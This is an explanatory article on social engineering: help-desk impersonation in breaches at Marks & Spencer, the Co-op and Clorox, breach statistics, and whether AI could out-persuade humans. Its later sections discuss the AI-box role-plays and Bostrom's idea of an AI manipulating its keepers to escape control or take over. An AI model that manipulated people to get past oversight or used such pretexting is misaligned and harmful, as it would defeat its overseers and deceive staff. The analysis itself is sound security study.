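# Social engineering and AI: can machines manipulate people better than humans can?

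## How does social engineering get around a secured system?

In computer security, social engineering means getting past a system's protections by influencing or deceiving people who have legitimate access, instead of breaking the technology. The attacker might phone an IT help desk and pose as an employee who has lost a phone, or email an accounts clerk in the name of a supplier. Until a few years ago, a person had to carry out every such conversation. Now a language model, an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation, can write the email and, with a synthetic voice, make the call. To judge whether it does this better than a practised human, we first need to understand what the human does and why it works.

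Phishing, the form of social engineering most people have met, uses a fraudulent message to get a click, a password or a payment. Tyler Buchanan, a 24-year-old from Dundee, admitted to a phishing campaign in a US plea agreement, which ITPro's *Brit pleads guilty amid Scattered Spider hacking spree claims* summarised in April 2026. Between 2021 and 2023, he and his partners sent hundreds of text messages to employees of the companies they were targeting. The messages seemed to come from the employer or its IT contractor and linked to copies of the real login page, which sent whatever employees typed to the thieves. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one target, and voice phishing is done by telephone, sometimes with a cloned voice.

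Nearly all of these use pretexting, which means inventing a situation or an identity that makes a request look legitimate. Pretexting doesn't require a computer. For example, private investigators working for Hewlett-Packard phoned telephone companies and posed as the people whose call records they wanted. After the scandal broke in 2006, Congress made pretexting for telephone records a federal felony.

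Because phishing yields passwords, many companies have added multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, typically a code or a prompt on the user's phone. Attackers then began to ask for the second proof as well. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the bureau and its partner agencies last updated in July 2025, describes criminals who posed as IT staff to get one-time codes from employees, and others who sent login prompts repeatedly until somebody pressed "Accept".

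### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, coercion

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, for example about who is speaking. A doctor who talks a patient out of smoking persuades without deceiving. A caller who gives a help desk a false name deceives the agent, but may then need little persuasion to get a password reset, because resetting employees' passwords is the agent's job. Coercion is using a threat to make someone comply, so the victim gives in knowingly. A ransomware gang can use both deception and coercion, first deceiving someone to get into a company's network, then locking the company's files and demanding money to release them.

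Manipulation can be roughly defined as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it, but philosophers dispute where that begins. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning, a guilt trip hardly counts, since the target may think the matter through and recognise a real obligation. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to induce a mistake, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its cause. Others treat it as pressure that stops short of a threat. An invented deadline in a phishing email is manipulative on almost any of these accounts, but philosophers can disagree about a real deadline mentioned three times to hurry the reader.

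Attackers mostly want compliance, which means getting the target to do something, such as click, disclose, pay or approve, whether or not any opinion changes. An agent who resets a password for an impostor has complied because of one false belief, about who was calling. So an experiment on political opinions and an experiment on clicks measure different things, even when both are called persuasion.

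### Inherited permissions

A company needs people who can reset a forgotten password, approve a payment or open an account for a new hire. Software can restrict who does these things, but it is much worse at checking why they do them. An attacker who tricks one of these people into following instructions can therefore use that person's permissions for as long as the deception lasts. Every technical control still works as designed, because an authorised person is doing an authorised thing. Computer scientists call the same fault in software the "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that carries out a request for someone with narrow ones. In 2015, for example, the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti lost nearly $47 million after fraudsters emailed new payment details to its accounts department, which already had the power to send money.

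Help desks are more valuable targets because an agent who can reset any employee's login can give away that employee's access, even if the employee is an administrator. Okta, whose software manages logins for other companies, describes such attacks on several of its American customers in *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023). Callers persuaded service desks to reset every second factor belonging to highly privileged users. The attackers used those accounts to raise the privileges of other accounts. They then impersonated other employees through a legitimate feature that lets administrators join companies' login systems after a merger.

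Companies can hardly close their help desks, since people forget passwords and lose phones. An Infosecurity Magazine article promoting a help-desk product says that a strong login may depend on the weakest recovery process behind it. Stricter recovery takes time and money, and telephone help desks exist largely so that companies can avoid resetting passwords in person. After hackers got into Transport for London's network in 2024, all 27,000 employees had to go to an office for a password reset, according to the National Crime Agency's July 2026 statement *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London*.

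### Marks & Spencer, April 2025

The attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer shows how this works on a large scale, although the public record of it has gaps. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the intruders got in on 17 April by impersonating someone, and that their entry involved a third party. He did not mention a help desk, but two security-company commentators in Computer Weekly's *One year on from the M&S cyber attack* (2026) do, and one of them says the callers asked an outside service desk to reset a password.

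The reset is better documented at the Co-op, a food retailer attacked eight days later. Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* the arrest of four people aged 17 to 20 over both attacks and a third on Harrods. Scattered Spider is a loose English-speaking criminal group that often poses as employees or contractors to deceive help desks.

A caller must first pass the desk's identity check. At the Co-op, the attackers posed as a colleague and answered the security questions, as Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, confirmed in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Anyone who knows the right facts about an employee can pass this kind of check. The FBI says the group collects such facts from social media, open sources, commercial databases and leaked data. Norman said the intruders at M&S also "appeared as an individual,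 with their details".

The next safeguard is the password. Rules about length and limits on guessing protect an account against someone who does not know its password, but they do not matter if the help desk resets it and gives the attacker a new one.

The second factor should stop a caller who has only a password. Norman listed dual-factor authentication among the protections a company should have, but did not say what happened to it in this attack. The FBI reports that the group's callers usually ask the service desk to move the second factor to a device they control. In Okta's cases, some attackers seem to have had the passwords before they called, so only the second factor remained in their way, and the service desk had the authority to remove it.

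After that the intruder logs in as an employee. Access rules still apply, but they let the intruder reach whatever the employee can. At this stage, the network's internal layout limits the damage. Norman said that M&S's mixture of old and new systems was hard to divide into compartments, which makes it easier for an intruder to move from one system to another. He also said that 50,000 people work on those systems, any of whom could provide the way in.

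Monitoring eventually caught both intrusions because it responds to what an account does, not to whose account it is. The Co-op's reset raised no alarm, but about an hour later the intruders began to misuse the account, and automatic defences restricted it within minutes. M&S noticed its intruders two days after they got in. The Co-op blocked the ransomware, though the attackers still copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, and restoring service took about two weeks. M&S estimated £300 million in lost profit before insurance. Detection speed was not the only factor in these outcomes. Elsey also credited the Co-op's separated networks, and Norman said that M&S's losses came partly from shutting down its own systems in defence.

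Accounts differ on how good the acting was. Norman called it "sophisticated impersonation" and denied that the intruders had simply asked for a new password, but a commentator from the security company Huntress told Computer Weekly that they had done more or less that. Both have an interest in their own version, and no recording is public.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, has sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. According to SecurityWeek, Clorox claims that over several calls Cognizant's staff reset passwords and second factors without verifying who was asking. In one alleged transcript, which appears in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller says he has no password and the agent offers to provide one. These claims are not court findings, and Cognizant replies that Clorox had hired it for a narrow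 set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably.

The best-known case is weaker evidence than any of these. Cybersecurity Dive reported that MGM Resorts, the casino company, disclosed a social-engineering attack in September 2023 and losses of more than $100 million. The well-known claim that a ten-minute call to the help desk was enough comes from a social-media post by VX-Underground, a group that collects malware. Good Morning America reported the claim but warned that authorities had not confirmed it.

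Any comparison between human and machine attackers depends on how much skill the attack requires. If help desk staff give out passwords on request, a brilliant impostor has no advantage over a mediocre one. If they ask questions with fixed answers, research matters more than charm. Persuasive talent helps most when staff can use their own judgment and have some reason to doubt the caller.

### Why people say yes

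Security trainers usually explain the agent's behavior on the call with the work of Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who studied salespeople, fund-raisers and advertisers up close and published *Influence* in 1984. He described six principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. All of them are shortcuts that usually serve people well, so it is hard to train people out of them.

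Authority is the easiest of Cialdini's principles to recognise in criminal cases. The callers in the FBI's advisory posed as the company's own IT department, whose instructions employees normally follow. Scarcity, the desire for whatever is about to run out, appears in security mostly as urgency. The caller says that the payment must go out today or that the meeting starts in five minutes, so there is no time to check. Reciprocity is the felt duty to return a favour, so a stranger who has just helped with a computer problem can more easily ask for something back. Liking works almost by default at a help desk, because the job rewards friendliness. Social proof is the tendency to do what others seem to be doing, and a caller can invoke it by mentioning that a colleague handled the same request last week. Commitment means that people who have agreed to a small request tend to agree to a larger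 one afterwards.

The list is more useful for describing a successful call afterwards than for predicting one. Most real calls mix several of the principles, and intrusion reports rarely contain enough detail to separate them. The FBI notes that Scattered Spider spreads its approach over several calls, which looks like commitment, but the FBI says the purpose is to learn how a company does its resets. Explaining the exchange that Clorox alleges hardly requires any of the six, because the caller claimed to be unable to log in and the agent's job was to help people with that problem.

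*The Art of Deception* (2002), by Kevin Mitnick and William Simon, made the subject widely known. Mitnick had been one of the most famous hackers in the United States and had gone to prison for hacking, and he presented the telephone as a tool at least as useful as the keyboard. In one story, a man waits for a snowstorm, rings a company's network centre pretending to be an employee stuck at home, and talks the operator into reading out a password that changes every day. Changing the password daily was a sound precaution against theft, but it didn't help here because the operator could see the current one. In another story, someone carries a large box of books to a restricted door and relies on the next person to hold it open. Both stories are plausible, but Mitnick and Simon invented nearly all of their examples, so the book can show how such tricks would work but not how often they do.

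## Are people the weakest part of secured systems?

Two popular books made the saying that people are the weakest link familiar. The first was *Secrets and Lies* (2000), in which the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared security to a chain that is only as secure as its weakest link. As a consultant, he had been surprised to find that the weak points of real systems lay in the hardware, the software, the networks and the people, not in the mathematics. In a later chapter, *The Human Factor*, he argued that even a system with secure hardware, software and networks would be at risk, because a useful system has to deal with users, and people "often represent the weakest link in the security chain".

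Mitnick made the claim without Schneier's "often". In *Security's Weakest Link*, the opening chapter of *The Art of Deception*, he called the human factor "truly security's weakest link". He recalled telling Congress that he could often get passwords from companies by pretending to be someone else and asking for them. Both men wrote from experience, Schneier of his clients' systems and Mitnick of his own break-ins, and neither gave figures.

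A company is more like a building with several doors than a chain. A chain carries its load through every link, but an intruder needs only one way in and can choose it. Calling people the weakest link therefore amounts to claiming that deceiving someone is usually the easiest way in. Nobody can directly observe how easy each way in is, but investigators do record which ones intruders used.

### How intruders get in

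The largest public record of this kind is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon, an American telecoms company, compiles the report every year from the cases of almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if there is proof that data reached someone who had no right to it.

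In 31% of these breaches, intruders first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent. That share was 20% a year earlier, and software flaws now rank first for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or guessed credentials for 13% and pretexting for 6%. Verizon uses "pretexting" only for deception with a live exchange, such as an email thread or a phone call, so that category includes voice phishing. The percentages exclude breaches that insiders caused by error or deliberate misuse.

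Attackers therefore got in through deception in about 22% of the breaches and through software flaws in 31%, which appears to contradict Mitnick. But the ranking is uncertain, because Verizon often doesn't know how attackers got the credentials they used. They may have come from phishing, from malware that copies saved passwords, or from an older leak. If all of them had come from deception, its share would rise to 35%, which is surely too high but would put it ahead of software flaws.

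The sample also affects the results. For this edition, Verizon added contributors and collected data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One flaw in a widely used product can let a gang into hundreds of companies, while a call to a help desk usually gets it into one, so counting breaches gives more weight to methods that work on many victims at once.

The balance between software flaws and phishing also varies by industry. Verizon attributes 22% of breaches in finance to software flaws and 20% to phishing. For retail, the figures are 42% and 9%. The impersonations at Marks & Spencer and the Co-op were therefore in an industry where attackers get in through software flaws far more often than through phishing.

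Verizon explains the change on its website by saying that hackers are "shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". Its figures support only the claim about exploiting systems. Phishing's share was 16% in both years. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon began to track pretexting as a separate way in. Without that change, credential abuse's share would have been 16%.

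### What the "human element" includes

People usually support the saying with a different number from the same report, 62%, which is the share of breaches with what Verizon calls a human element. SANS, which sells security training, cited this figure when it was 68% as evidence that people "represent the greatest risk to an organization" in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) cites the 62% figure in recommending staff training.

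Most of the human element is not social engineering. In the 2025 edition, 60% of Verizon's breaches had a human element. DomainTools, a company that sells data on internet addresses, reproduces the breakdown. Credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social actions (Verizon's term for deceiving, manipulating or intimidating someone) in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%. The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 60%. An employee who types a password into a fake login page, for example, adds to the figures for both credential abuse and social actions. Subtracting the 23% with social actions from the 60% leaves roughly 37% of breaches that had a human element but no deception.

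A hospital clerk who emails a patient's records to the wrong address causes a breach with a human element, although no attacker is involved. Stolen passwords are harder to classify. In 2009 RockYou leaked 32 million of its users' passwords, which it had stored unencrypted. The BCS Interaction Group, a British society of interface specialists, asked in its magazine whether the users were to blame. Reusing a RockYou password at work was a smaller mistake than RockYou's, and a thief can log in with that password without persuading anybody.

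Verizon's measure also leaves out employees who steal data on purpose, because it covers only the "non-intentional" human element. It doesn't count slow software repair either, although people decide when to install a fix. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that Verizon tracked in 2025, and the median fix took 43 days. Counting those delays would make the percentage much larger and even less informative about deception.

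The figures in the 2026 edition that people most easily confuse are these:

| Measure | Share of breaches | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | 62% | Deception, honest errors, abused credentials and contact with malware |
| Social actions | 21% | Deception or manipulation at any stage |
| Social Engineering pattern | 16% | Cases that Verizon classes as mainly social engineering |
| Phishing as the way in | 16%* | Intrusions that began with a fraudulent message |
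| Pretexting as the way in | 6%* | Intrusions that began with a live deception |
| Software flaw as the way in | 31%* | Intrusions that began with an exploited vulnerability |

*Excluding breaches caused by insiders' errors or deliberate misuse.

The two 16% figures match by coincidence. Of the six figures, the 21% comes closest to measuring how much of the problem is social engineering. That is still a large share of breaches, but it is a third of the number usually quoted.

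### Many people, one mistake

Schneier and Mitnick may nevertheless have noticed something real, which has more to do with the number of people than with their gullibility. Suppose an attacker sends a fraudulent message to n employees, and each of them falls for it with probability p, independently of the others. One employee resists with probability 1 − p, and all of them resist with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gives in is therefore

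1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 500 employees independently has a 1.5% chance of falling for an attack, the chance that at least one does exceeds 99.9%. The 1.5% figure is realistic for clicks, since Verizon reports a median click rate of 1.4% in the simulated phishing emails that companies send to their own staff. It found about 2% for simulated calls and text messages, though from only 35 campaigns. If each employee's chance falls to 0.1%, the attacker's chance of fooling at least one of the 500 is still about 39%.

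Large companies face worse odds. An attacker who targets all 50,000 people on Marks & Spencer's systems has a less than even chance of fooling at least one of them only if p, the chance of fooling any one person, is below about one in 72,000. No plausible amount of care would get a whole workforce to that level. Even at a company of 500, halving p from 1.5% to 0.75% would reduce the attacker's chance of success only from 99.9% to about 98%.

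The formula applies equally to machines, such as 500 laptops that each have a small chance of missing an update. A workforce can therefore be easy to penetrate even when almost every member is hard to fool, and "weakest link" describes such a workforce poorly.

The assumption of independence often fails, however, because employees receive the same message and work behind the same defences. Suppose a spam filter blocks a certain email at half of all companies, and 3% of employees fall for it at the rest. The average is still 1.5%, but only about half of the companies with 500 staff have a victim, instead of nearly all. Once one employee reports the message, the security team can also delete it from everyone else's inbox, so the chance of success falls as the attack goes on. Help desk agents can warn each other about a suspicious caller, but a bad reset procedure makes them all vulnerable at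 once.

Employees also differ in how careful they are. If they act independently, this variation makes the attacker's odds slightly better than the formula gives for the same average. An attacker who researches the staff first can target the people most likely to agree.

More important, p has to be the probability that the attacker gets what they need, which usually takes more than a click. The employee may close the fake page without typing anything, the company may require a second factor, or the account may not give access to anything valuable. Each of these possibilities lowers p. The arithmetic is a strong argument against systems in which a single click is a disaster, but a weaker argument that people usually cause disasters.

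### Blaming the users

A year before Schneier's book appeared, Adams and Sasse (1999) disputed the assumption behind the saying in *Users Are Not the Enemy*. They accepted that employees often break security rules, but denied that carelessness was the reason and argued that many of the rules were unworkable.

Their evidence came from 139 questionnaires, about half of them from employees of one technology company, and from 30 interviews there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. The true share may be higher, since the other half left the question blank. Employees had to remember many passwords and change them often. One interviewee said he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Others met the requirement to change passwords by adding a new number to the same word each time, then forgot which number they were on.

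Employees also knew little about the threat, partly because security departments told them as little as possible. One thought a stranger was unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name, not realising that attackers use software to try dictionaries of words and names. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which the security department regards users as a danger, explains little and tightens the rules. These take more effort to follow, so users find ways around them, which confirms the department's opinion.

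Security rules shape what an impostor can plausibly ask for. If the IT department regularly asks employees for their passwords, a stranger who does the same sounds normal. A policy that makes people forget their passwords also helps impostors, because the help desk gets a steady stream of genuine reset requests and a fake one is harder to notice. Adams and Sasse began their study because resets were costing the technology company too much.

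*Securing User Passwords*, a letter written at the time to the journal that had published Adams and Sasse's article, granted that they had made many sensible points but objected that they never explained how to compose a password that is both easy to remember and hard to crack. The problem was still unresolved about a decade later, when a slide presentation called *Designing for the Human Element in Security* listed the conferences, books and university courses that had since appeared on usable security, and then asked whether security had become any more usable. It noted that biometrics had not replaced passwords, although an expert had predicted in 2000 that they would.

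Some of the interviews also give reason not to view users too generously. One man used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions because he knew the company could trace actions to individual accounts and wanted them to get the blame. Redesigning the password rules would not have made him honest. Adams and Sasse claim only that most users behave securely when they see a reason to. Employees at the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords, which supports this claim.

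The study's bigger limitation here is that it concerns how people handle passwords, not how they respond to a liar. Better rules would remove some of the situations an impostor exploits, but a help desk with excellent rules still has to deal with people it can't see. Schneier is therefore still right that any system people use can be attacked through them. Adams and Sasse are persuasive on the separate question of whose mistake it is when that happens. If a tired clerk approves a false request because the proper check takes two days, the attacker got in through the clerk, but the company needs to fix the two-day check.

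### If AI finds the software flaws

AI systems have recently become much better at finding software flaws, which could make people either less or more attractive as targets. Attackers who can easily find flaws have less reason to trick people. But software makers can use the same tools to find and repair flaws before a product ships, and if they repair enough of them, intruders will have to rely more on deception.

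How quickly companies fix flaws will probably decide which effect comes first. Verizon found that 35% of known, actively exploited flaws were still open four weeks after detection in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The number a typical company had to fix rose from 11 to 16. In every year Verizon examined, companies fixed only 30 to 40% of these flaws in the first week. It now advises companies to prepare for many more fixes as AI uncovers more flaws. If they can't keep up, attackers will benefit from the discoveries first, and manipulating people will become relatively less attractive for a while.

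Exploiting software flaws can't fully replace deceiving people. An exploited flaw often gives an intruder only a foothold. The Center for Internet Security, citing Verizon's data, reports that 83% of cases in which intruders gained higher privileges involved no software flaw. In Verizon's data on how intruders get in, 39% of breaches involved abused credentials at some stage, three times as many as began with them. Fraudsters who persuade an accounts department to send them money, as happened at Ubiquiti, may not need to break into anything.

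AI also makes deception easier, so both sides of the comparison between people and software are changing. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users it had taken action against. Of the techniques for getting into a system that these users sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved software flaws. Phishing's share of actual breaches has barely changed in recent years.

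Verizon's figures can't establish that AI contributed to the rise in exploited software flaws, although Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's briefing for executives, lists faster AI-assisted attacks among the causes. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw had been growing for several editions of Verizon's report, and the data end in October 2025. Verizon points out in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that this was before the latest advances in frontier models.

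If Verizon keeps to its schedule, the 2027 edition of its report will be the first to cover most of 2026. Even that may not settle the matter, because the report gives each method of entry as a share of all breaches. Phishing's share could fall because attackers exploited more software flaws, even if they deceived as many people as before. To find out whether attackers were deceiving fewer people, researchers would need to follow the same companies over several years and count attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

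## What would it mean for AI to manipulate people better than humans do?

The claim that a machine could manipulate people better than any human is older than today's chatbots. It came from a debate in the early 2000s, among people who expected AI to overtake human intelligence, about how to keep such a system from doing harm. A common suggestion was to seal it in a computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thought this "AI box" would fail because "humans are not secure". He argued that a system much more intelligent than its programmers could make one of them want to release it.

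### The AI-box role-plays

Some people told Yudkowsky that no words could ever make them release such a system, so he offered to test this. He would play the AI, and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if he was still in the box at the end. Neither would reveal what they had said. The first two gatekeepers both let him out. He named them in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, as Nathan Russell, who played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean, who played in July with $20 at stake.

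He then published detailed rules for future games, and said he had followed the AI player's rules in both of his own games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so tricking someone into typing the words does not count. Gatekeepers can refuse for a bad reason or no reason, and can drop out of character, but they have to keep talking until the time is up.

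Yudkowsky described three more games in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, online by December 2008. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing the AI. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first of the three games and lost the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

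Three releases in five games is impressive for something many people thought impossible, but it is almost no guide to how often people would give in. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They were far from random, because Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to accept only people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded. He relaxed it for the three later players, who seemed to him merely curious. Anyone with firm opinions on containing a superintelligence has thought about AI much more than a typical employee, which might make them harder or easier to persuade. Yudkowsky was also the persuader in every game, so more games would still have measured only his skill.

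Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and decide that they would have held out. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the players followed the rules or find out why three gatekeepers gave in. One forum commenter suspected that the games were faked. Hal Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game, which would at least have recorded how determined the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

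It is also unclear what we can learn from a human playing the AI. If a human can persuade a gatekeeper to let him out, a far more intelligent machine should find it easier. But the gatekeepers knew that they were typing to Yudkowsky and that no dangerous machine would get loose. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum post written in a day, makes this objection and adds that prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. The comparison with prisons is weaker than it looks, because prisons are organised so that no single guard can decide to release someone, whereas a help desk agent can often reset a password alone.

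In the role-plays, at least two people who could not imagine giving in gave in, so a gatekeeper's confidence is a poor guarantee. The role-plays provide less evidence about real attacks, because the rules removed important options from both sides. The AI player could not trick the gatekeeper into releasing it by accident, although deception is an impostor's main method. It also could not try someone else, such as a night janitor with a mobile phone, whom Yudkowsky mentions as a way out where security is lax. The gatekeeper could not leave, ask a friend or insist on a second person's approval.

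### Bostrom's superpower and Altman's forecast

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including social manipulation. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, an AI could use this power to escape human control, win support and get others to act as it wished. A passage quoted in Reason's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, repeats Yudkowsky's point: "Human beings are not secure systems".

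According to the summary, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A machine that outperformed every individual salesperson and fraudster would not qualify if people working together could match it.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom simply assumed great intelligence would bring nearly unlimited power, including power over people's minds. Davis pointed out that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared had brought no such gain in power. He also argued that a master manipulator would need to understand morality well, since people resist anyone who seems completely amoral, and concluded that it should not be hard to make the machine moral. It is plausible that a manipulator would need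 this understanding, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because fraudsters often know exactly what their victims consider decent and exploit it.

In a social-media post on 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI head Sam Altman said he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He did not define superhuman persuasion or, as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* (2023) noted, elaborate on those outcomes. Bostrom thought manipulation could come late, after an AI that was good at AI research had used that skill to build its own social skills, but if Altman is right, it will come early, in systems that are otherwise unremarkable.

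Two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen about a different worry, that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people quite hard to persuade. This worry has little to do with social engineering, because nobody is trying to get past any safeguard. It also depends more on how many people use the same model than on how persuasive the model is in any one conversation.

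### The argument from isolation

The reasoning behind the AI box can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A technically isolated system still exchanges messages with at least one person.
2. That person can do something that the system cannot do for itself, such as connect it to a network.
3. The system's messages can affect whether the person does it.
4. Therefore the system's isolation is only as strong as that person's resistance.

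This is hard to dispute, partly because it leaves open how strong the resistance is. Concluding that the system will get out requires the further premise that it can overcome the resistance. The role-plays were meant to make that premise believable, and Bostrom's social-manipulation superpower amounts to assuming it.

Designers can also weaken the argument by limiting what the person can do. If two people have to approve a connection separately, persuading one of them isn't enough. If the operator can't make a connection, the system has to persuade someone else. In 2002, Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variation on his game, but said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated.

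The premises can also describe human attackers. The Co-op intruders could not enter the system on their own, but they reached someone who could let them in. For an AI, premise 1 now holds on a larger scale than the early debate foresaw. Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that about a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. Few of those people could release an isolated system, but many have passwords, payment rights or administrator accounts at work. As with phishing a large workforce, a system that could ask enough of them would need only a small chance of success with each.

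### Better than whom?

"Better than humans" can mean at least four things, and they differ enormously in how much they claim.

The most modest claim is that AI persuades better than an average person. This is a low bar, since *Levels of superpersuasion* estimates that most people spend no more than about 1% of their time on becoming persuasive. The claim is also easy to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a model or an ordinary human, give both persuaders the same goal, information and time, and compare the results with those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade. They have to decide whether to tell people if they are talking to a model. A model might do well when people think it is human and badly when they don't, and a fraudster would care mostly about the first result.

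A harder test is whether AI beats experts. The result depends on which experts, because a debating champion, a charity fund-raiser and a telephone fraudster are good at different things. For social engineering, the right comparison is with someone who deceives help-desk staff for a living. Criminals are unlikely to take part in a study, but researchers could hire the professionals who use the same methods to test companies' staff.

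Nobody can test directly whether AI is more persuasive than every human, because nobody knows who the best human persuader is. Famous leaders are a poor basis for comparison because their success depended heavily on circumstances. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, whose influence at the Russian court came largely from the imperial couple's belief that he could heal their son. The post suggests that a machine might match the most persuasive people in history, and do so in many personalised conversations at once, but considers anything beyond that unlikely.

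The strongest claim is that AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Whether that is true depends on how far people can be manipulated, whereas the more modest claims only compare one persuader with another. Suppose the best human caller persuades 3 out of 100 help desk agents to perform an improper reset, and a machine persuades 6. The machine succeeds twice as often, but 94 agents still refuse. So even if AI clearly outperformed experts, that would not show that it could manipulate almost anyone.

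Bryan Caplan, an economist whom the post quotes, is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. A persuader with months to work would have more room, but the post's more general point is that intelligence can't always make up for limited means of influence. A superhuman chess program, for example, would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. To control someone's behaviour through text or sound, a machine would have to learn enough about that person's brain from what they say to predict which words would work. The brain may be too chaotic for that, or simulating it may take too much computation. However, researchers who know the internal workings of an AI model can construct innocent-looking inputs that make it produce a chosen output, and human brains might have similar weaknesses. No one has found such an input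 for a person, and nobody could ethically test the extreme cases.

A machine only as good as a mediocre human caller, but much cheaper, would let attackers make more calls, so they don't need anything like this power.

### Better at what?

A persuader can also succeed in four different ways, and being good at one does not imply being good at the others.

| Outcome | What researchers can measure | What it might look like in an attack |
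|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Agreement with a statement, compared with a control group | An employee comes to think that a security rule is pointless |
| False belief about identity | How many people misjudge who or what is speaking | An agent believes that the caller works for the company |
| Trust | Whether people rely on the speaker without checking | An employee regularly follows an online contact's technical advice |
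| Compliance | How many people do what the speaker asks | An agent resets the password |

The role-plays measured compliance. The gatekeepers knew who was talking to them and may have been just as opposed to releasing a real AI afterwards as before. Altman worries that a model could subtly change its users' opinions. An impostor who calls a help desk mainly needs staff to believe a false identity, so a machine with a perfect copy of an employee's voice could be excellent at this without being any good at argument.

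Trust is the hardest of these to assess, since it depends on what people compare the machine with. Altman said in his conversation with Cowen that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company. He also said that people trust other people far more than an AI, even when they shouldn't, and gave the example of choosing between a human doctor and a better AI doctor. Both can be true, because people can trust ChatGPT more than other technology products and still trust it less than a person.

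None of these outcomes shows by itself that a machine has manipulated anyone, since it may have changed people's minds with accurate facts. Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind quoted by the University of Birmingham, says one might want AI to persuade people to eat better, for example. To find out whether a machine manipulates people better than humans do, researchers have to look at how it got its result, such as by checking whether what it said was true.

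### Why AI might have the advantage

A human fraudster has to study a company's jargon before a call, and may be lost if the conversation turns to payroll software. A language model has trained on text about nearly every trade, so it can talk plausibly to an accountant and then to a network engineer. It can also adjust its approach to each of them, although *Levels of superpersuasion* expresses doubt that tailoring a message to the individual works much better than using about a hundred types of message for different kinds of people.

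Patience is another advantage. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a game wrecked him for that day and the next. A model can start the next conversation at once, in the same tone, and can keep up a friendly correspondence for months when a human would get bored or need to be paid. It can also hold thousands of conversations in parallel, which makes it practical to approach people a human fraudster wouldn't consider worth the time, though it doesn't make any one conversation more convincing.

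A model could also learn from more attempts than any salesperson makes in a lifetime if its operators recorded which messages worked and trained it on them.

### Why it might not

How much a machine can learn from feedback depends on the kind of outcome. A chess program gets a clear result after every game, but someone who changes a person's mind rarely finds out whether the change lasted, and people often agree out of politeness. Feedback on large requests is also scarce, because few people ever hand over their savings or break a serious rule for a stranger. The sender of a phishing email, however, can see within minutes who followed a link, and can compare thousands of versions of the message. The shortage of feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will soon excel at changing deep convictions, but little reason to doubt that it will excel at phishing.

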